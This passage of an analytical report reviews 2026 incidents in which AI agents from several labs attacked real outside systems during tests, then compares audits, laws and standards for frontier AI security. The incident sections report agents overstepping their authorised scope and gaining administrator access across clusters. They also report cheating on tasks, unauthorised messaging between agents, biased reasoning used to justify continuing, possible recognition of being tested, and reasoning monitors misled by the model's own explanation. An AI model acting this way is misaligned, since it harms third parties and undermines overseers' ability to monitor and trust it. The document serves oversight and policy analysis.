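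Anthropic replayed the incidents to see whether its monitors would have caught them. It reports that the new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but gives no rate. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, but three cases are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a miss rate as high as 63%. Testers also have to switch these filters off to measure a model's full ability, so the result applies more to released products than to tests.

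The most useful result is that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because they, like the model, accepted its argument that it was in a simulation. A monitor that judges actions by the model's explanation can make the same mistake as the model, so the developer also needs one that uses only network traffic. AISI's general security monitoring detected Mythos 5 from network traffic, though only after the model had acted.

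OpenAI removed the package store from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, and it is using its own models to look for weaknesses in these barriers. It also requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every training run or evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

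OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight when it improved the monitors used in its investigation. If the deployed monitors share those improvements, the test shows that they can recognise an attack OpenAI has already studied, but it is much weaker evidence that they would recognise a new one.

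Detection was also only part of the problem, because on 27 June staff received an alert and let the run continue. Under a new rule that addresses this more directly, responders paged about a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face process to administrator access across several clusters, so a pause within an hour or two would have prevented much of the damage.

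In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. That may still be too often when many agents run at once. Suppose that the rate falls from one agent in ten to one in a thousand. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one attacks is

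1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

and that agent could show the others how.

AISI will now require a reason for granting internet access, restrict which destinations models can reach, and monitor runs live.

### Operational mistake or misaligned behaviour

On 30 July Anthropic judged its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. There was a good argument for this, because the prompt told Claude to attack a target and wrongly said that it was offline, so treating real systems as simulated was an understandable error. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

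By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its view of the models. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. It now says the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic thinks that these faults and the operational mistake contributed, and suspects that flawed training environments were partly responsible.

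The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original run and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Opus 4.7, however, went ahead with the attack significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, which suggests that stating the scope in the prompt will help with some models.

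AISI's case is harder to explain as a mistake about the network, because its models were supposed to have internet access. Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI cannot yet say when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people.

OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned but calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The outlier description is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own finding that the more serious kinds of cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during training.

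Under either reading, a security case's claim that outsiders are safe should hold even if the model tries to reach them. If the cause was a mistake about the network, testers will make other mistakes. If it was the model's behaviour, the next model may behave differently, and nobody can yet specify how.

Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models recognising that they are being tested. If they do recognise the test, they might pass it without being safe elsewhere, so the improvement would be poor evidence of their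 safety.

### Outside reviews of the incidents

Most of these facts come from the organisations whose safeguards failed. METR has called for independent investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping sandboxes, so developers had reason before July to treat models as possible attackers.

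Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the Hugging Face case for METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wider access for at least eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information. AISI also plans a METR review.

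Public disclosure has been incomplete. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carried a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters made it public. A review with a narrow scope can also leave disclosure incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the METR and Redwood team to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in late May and the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face's production systems.

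## Laws, official standards and outside auditors

METR and Redwood studied the week that OpenAI asked them to study. A law, a standard or an audit contract can settle beforehand what a developer must show, who may see it, and who decides whether it is good enough. The main instruments so far are the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NIST is also writing voluntary guidance for companies.

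| Instrument | What the developer owes | Who judges it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | An argument that the risks are acceptable, and a list of security measures | The European Commission's AI Office, in confidence | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law |
| SB 53 | A published description of its own practices | The state's attorney general | Binding since January 2026 |
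| White House Accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | The auditor and a committee of the company's board | None |
| NIST guidance | Nothing | Nobody, unless a contract or a law adopts it | None |

### Europe asks for an argument and California for a disclosure

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect those models and the infrastructure they run on against cyberattack. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

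A signatory first sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it means to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outside groups. It then puts in place the measures listed in an appendix to the Code, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. One listed measure is a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. The hypothetical developer's register omitted the host drives.

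When the company puts a model on the market, it gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. In it, the company has to justify its decision to proceed, explain how its security measures meet the goal, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These amount to a claim, an argument and possible defeaters, so the report is closer to a security case than anything the other instruments require. But the company chooses its own security goal. It can leave out attacks by leading states if it does not expect them, and the AI Office then has to decide whether that expectation is reasonable. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

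SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It applies most fully to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against theft and tampering. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company with weak security can comply by describing it accurately. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

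Other American rules go further on auditing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in October 2026 California created a process for validating AI auditors, that Illinois requires safety audits, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. It takes up one page and describes four layers:

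1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

On 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

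National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not legally binding, names no agency to supervise it and does not establish what an auditor must test. The companies can hire their auditors a month before they settle the standards. They will coordinate the work through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. Each company picks its auditor, helps to write the standard and reports the result to its own board. Crowell & Moring warn that the companies' agreement on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

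The Accord's controls are mostly about what models do. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models for hacking and for dangerous biological knowledge without asking whether a criminal could steal the weights. OpenAI's first agreements, which it says support its commitments under the Accord, have this emphasis. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments:

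- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training.
- **METR** will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

The assessors can get checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers. This is much better access than outsiders usually have, and it should help support the claim that no model under test will attack outside systems. But none of the four assignments is about protecting the weights. The access also slightly complicates any claim that the weights are secure, because an assessor who can reach unreleased checkpoints is one more insider the developer has to consider.

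### What NIST covers and leaves out

NIST's draft SP 800-239 could eventually give auditors something to test against. Public comment on it closed on 25 September 2026. The draft divides a data center into four zones (computing, storage, outside access and management), discusses 14 threats and challenges, and offers six groups of remedies, such as stronger monitoring and human approval for critical actions.

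Several of the threats would add defeaters to the hypothetical developer's case. Each server has a small management processor that works independently of the operating system and can change how the machine starts up. An intruder who controls it might not appear in the operating system's logs. Accelerator memory that isn't cleared between jobs can expose one customer's data to the next. Defective chips sometimes produce wrong answers without an error message, which also affects the integrity claim. An auditor who repeats part of a training run and gets different weights cannot tell immediately whether the cause was tampering or a defective chip.

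The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST leaves the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative, although it briefly describes supply chain and insider threats. Of the five routes in the worked claim, the draft therefore helps most with the network and least with physical access. It is also an analysis and sets no controls that a company could be tested against. NIST intends it as groundwork for later guidelines and acknowledges the lack of established standards for AI data centers.

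In a second project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST plans to produce five lists of controls, called overlays, based on the same catalogue that the SL5 draft uses. Four are for organisations that use or adapt AI, including AI agents, and the fifth is for developers. They will address components such as training data and model weights. So far NIST has released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, so the developer overlay, which matters most here, will not be ready for the first audits under the Accord.

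### What each level of audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the differences between outside audits visible. Without them, a company can say that an outsider audited it whether the auditor spent three weeks sending questions to a model or a year inside the company.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What could escape notice |
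|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, statements by staff | One system shows no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, months or more | Some model internals, sample logs, security documents and safety cases, incident records, interviews | The company does what it claims in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled, sophisticated fraud |
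| AAL-3, several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | The conclusion is very likely true, and most corner-cutting would have come to light | Compromised monitoring, collusion, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | The conclusion holds even if the company tries to cheat | Completely new tricks, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

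They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000–600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 with heavy investment.

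These levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. An AAL measures how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, which may be unfavorable. For example, an AAL-3 audit might establish with high confidence that a company has reached only SL2.

An AAL-1 auditor would read the asset register and accept it, and so would miss the forgotten host drives. An AAL-2 auditor would also test a sample of drives, but would find the forgotten ones only by looking beyond the register. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope when something looks wrong, since a company can satisfy a narrow audit while leaving critical risks unexamined. OpenAI's four assessors have some of the access an AAL-2 auditor would have, but each examines a much narrower question than an AAL-2 auditor of the company would.

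AAL-4 is currently the least convincing level. It relies partly on hardware attestation, which cheap physical attacks have already defeated. OpenAI and Anthropic have also found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-4 audit could miss flaws of this kind.

An audit at any level describes the company as it was at the time. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them changes.

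### Evidence from nuclear power, chemicals and health care

Other industries have had outside checks on security for decades. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American regimes and concluded that a regime needs an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for failure. Where one of these was weak, more organisations failed to adopt the required security.

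The best evidence concerns verification. In the early years of HIPAA, the American law on patient data, the health department relied mainly on organisations' assessments of themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures and many organisations without basic safeguards. The Department of Defense similarly let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication or proper handling of known flaws. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. These cases suggest that statements like those SB 53 requires will often be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive.

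An outside check is only useful if it can detect failure. Researchers found that some scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. HIPAA's overseers had too few staff. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were 60 for more than a million organisations, or one for about every 17,000.

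Nuclear power has the strongest consequences for poor security. Operators must report events that could compromise security, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects operators with repeated or serious problems. It can suspend or revoke a reactor's licence, without which the reactor cannot run. By contrast, a developer that failed an audit under the Accord could continue training. The electricity industry tried voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. The industry's own standards body asked Congress for the power to impose penalties and received it in 2005. Legal powers can also lapse. The government can no longer enforce its security rules for chemical plants because its authority to do so expired in 2023.

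Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to determine which regime produced the best security. Their evidence shows what makes organisations follow rules, but not whether those rules stop attackers. It is still a good reason to expect more from audits with consequences than from promises.

### Who can read the whole case

All of these checks require somebody to see the developer's evidence. This is the main difficulty with security cases, because a good case records the developer's doubts. In the hypothetical case, one sentence states that the host drives hold unencrypted weights and are missing from the register, and a thief who read it would know exactly what to steal. If the developer deletes that sentence before publication, the public cannot distinguish the argument from one that never had a flaw.

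How much publishing a security case would help an attacker depends on the kind of argument it makes. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A cap on outbound data meets that test. The developer could publish the limit of 1,270 bytes per second and its diagram of the limiter, and a thief would learn mainly that the network is a bad route. Other arguments depend on keeping guards' routines, detection rules or unrepaired gaps secret. A developer whose security relies more on design can therefore publish more of its case. It can also publish the top claim, the attackers in scope, the period covered and the number of people with access to the weights.

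Somebody else has to read the rest, and there are two main candidates.

**Governments** can compel disclosure and may know about attacks that companies don't. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the model report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. One option that Mitch and colleagues describe would add inspections and break-in attempts by government teams. But an office that holds the security cases of every leading developer is a valuable target for spies. A government may also be a customer of the companies it reviews, or want their models for its own purposes, and the public has to trust that these interests do not influence the verdict.

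**Accredited auditors** can read the case without taking it away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and that different auditors see different parts. But the worked claim holds only if somebody adds up the losses through all five routes, so a lead auditor has to see the whole argument even if specialists do not.

Auditors also depend on their clients for income. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited all six signatories of the Accord for equal fees, and had no other business, would get 17% from each. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, which is a fair question, although Desai's own firm sells AI assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit overseer modelled on the body that supervises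 the auditors of American public companies. It would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want payment methods that keep auditors from depending on the companies they examine, and consider these essential at AAL-3.

Neither kind of confidential review tells the public much unless a summary follows. Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report, while the company publishes the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. The value of such a summary depends on how often companies fail. Suppose that an auditor passes 90% of companies whose claims are true and 60% of those whose claims are false. On the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure, a pass scores

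(0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.2

which is weak support. If the auditor passes only 10% of the false claims, it scores 0.8. Companies can also correct problems before the auditor publishes, which is good for security but means that most summaries will be favourable. An overseer could help by publishing how many serious problems each auditor found and how long the repairs took, without describing them.

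Under SB 53, a developer may remove details from its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the nature of what it removed, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could also publish a hash of its complete assurance case on the day it signs the case. After an incident, an investigator could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the case, and the hash would reveal nothing useful to a thief.

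### Fixed lists and open arguments

The reviewer also needs a standard to judge the case against. A list of controls is the easiest to enforce, but it goes out of date. A review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants considered it no longer relevant. Frontier AI changes much faster than chemical plants do, so RAND's 262 controls for SL3 will need frequent revision. Rigid rules can also lead organisations to treat security as finished once they have completed the prescribed steps, a security expert told Mitch and colleagues.

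Rules that specify only the outcome last longer and suit different sites. A wall around a chemical plant makes sense, but a university with one laboratory of dangerous chemicals does better to control access to that building. The objection to such rules is that they are hard to enforce, because reviewers disagree about how much security is enough, small organisations struggle to write risk assessments, and somebody has to read each plan. Brundage and colleagues add that loose standards let companies look for a lenient auditor.

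Some of these objections are weaker for frontier AI. HIPAA's overseers could never read a million security arguments, but the Accord has only six signatories, all of which can afford specialists. Even at $2 million per audit, auditing all six annually would cost $12 million a year, less than a third of what the $2 billion data center in the earlier example loses in one idle month. The shortage of qualified reviewers is probably a greater obstacle than the cost.

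Combining the two approaches reduces the disagreement between reviewers. The payment card standard lists detailed controls but lets a company substitute its own if it can show that they meet the same objective. The EU Code works in a similar way. A regulator can quickly penalise a company that has neither a required control nor a substitute, and its experts can spend their time assessing the argument that the controls are enough.

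Regulators can also require a company to name the attackers, state the assumptions, answer every recorded defeater and give the case's expiry date, and they can enforce these requirements without judging the quality of the argument. A poor argument could still meet all of them. Stopping it would take a skilled reviewer whose refusal has consequences, such as a delayed release or a lost contract. The Accord attaches no consequences to a reviewer's refusal.
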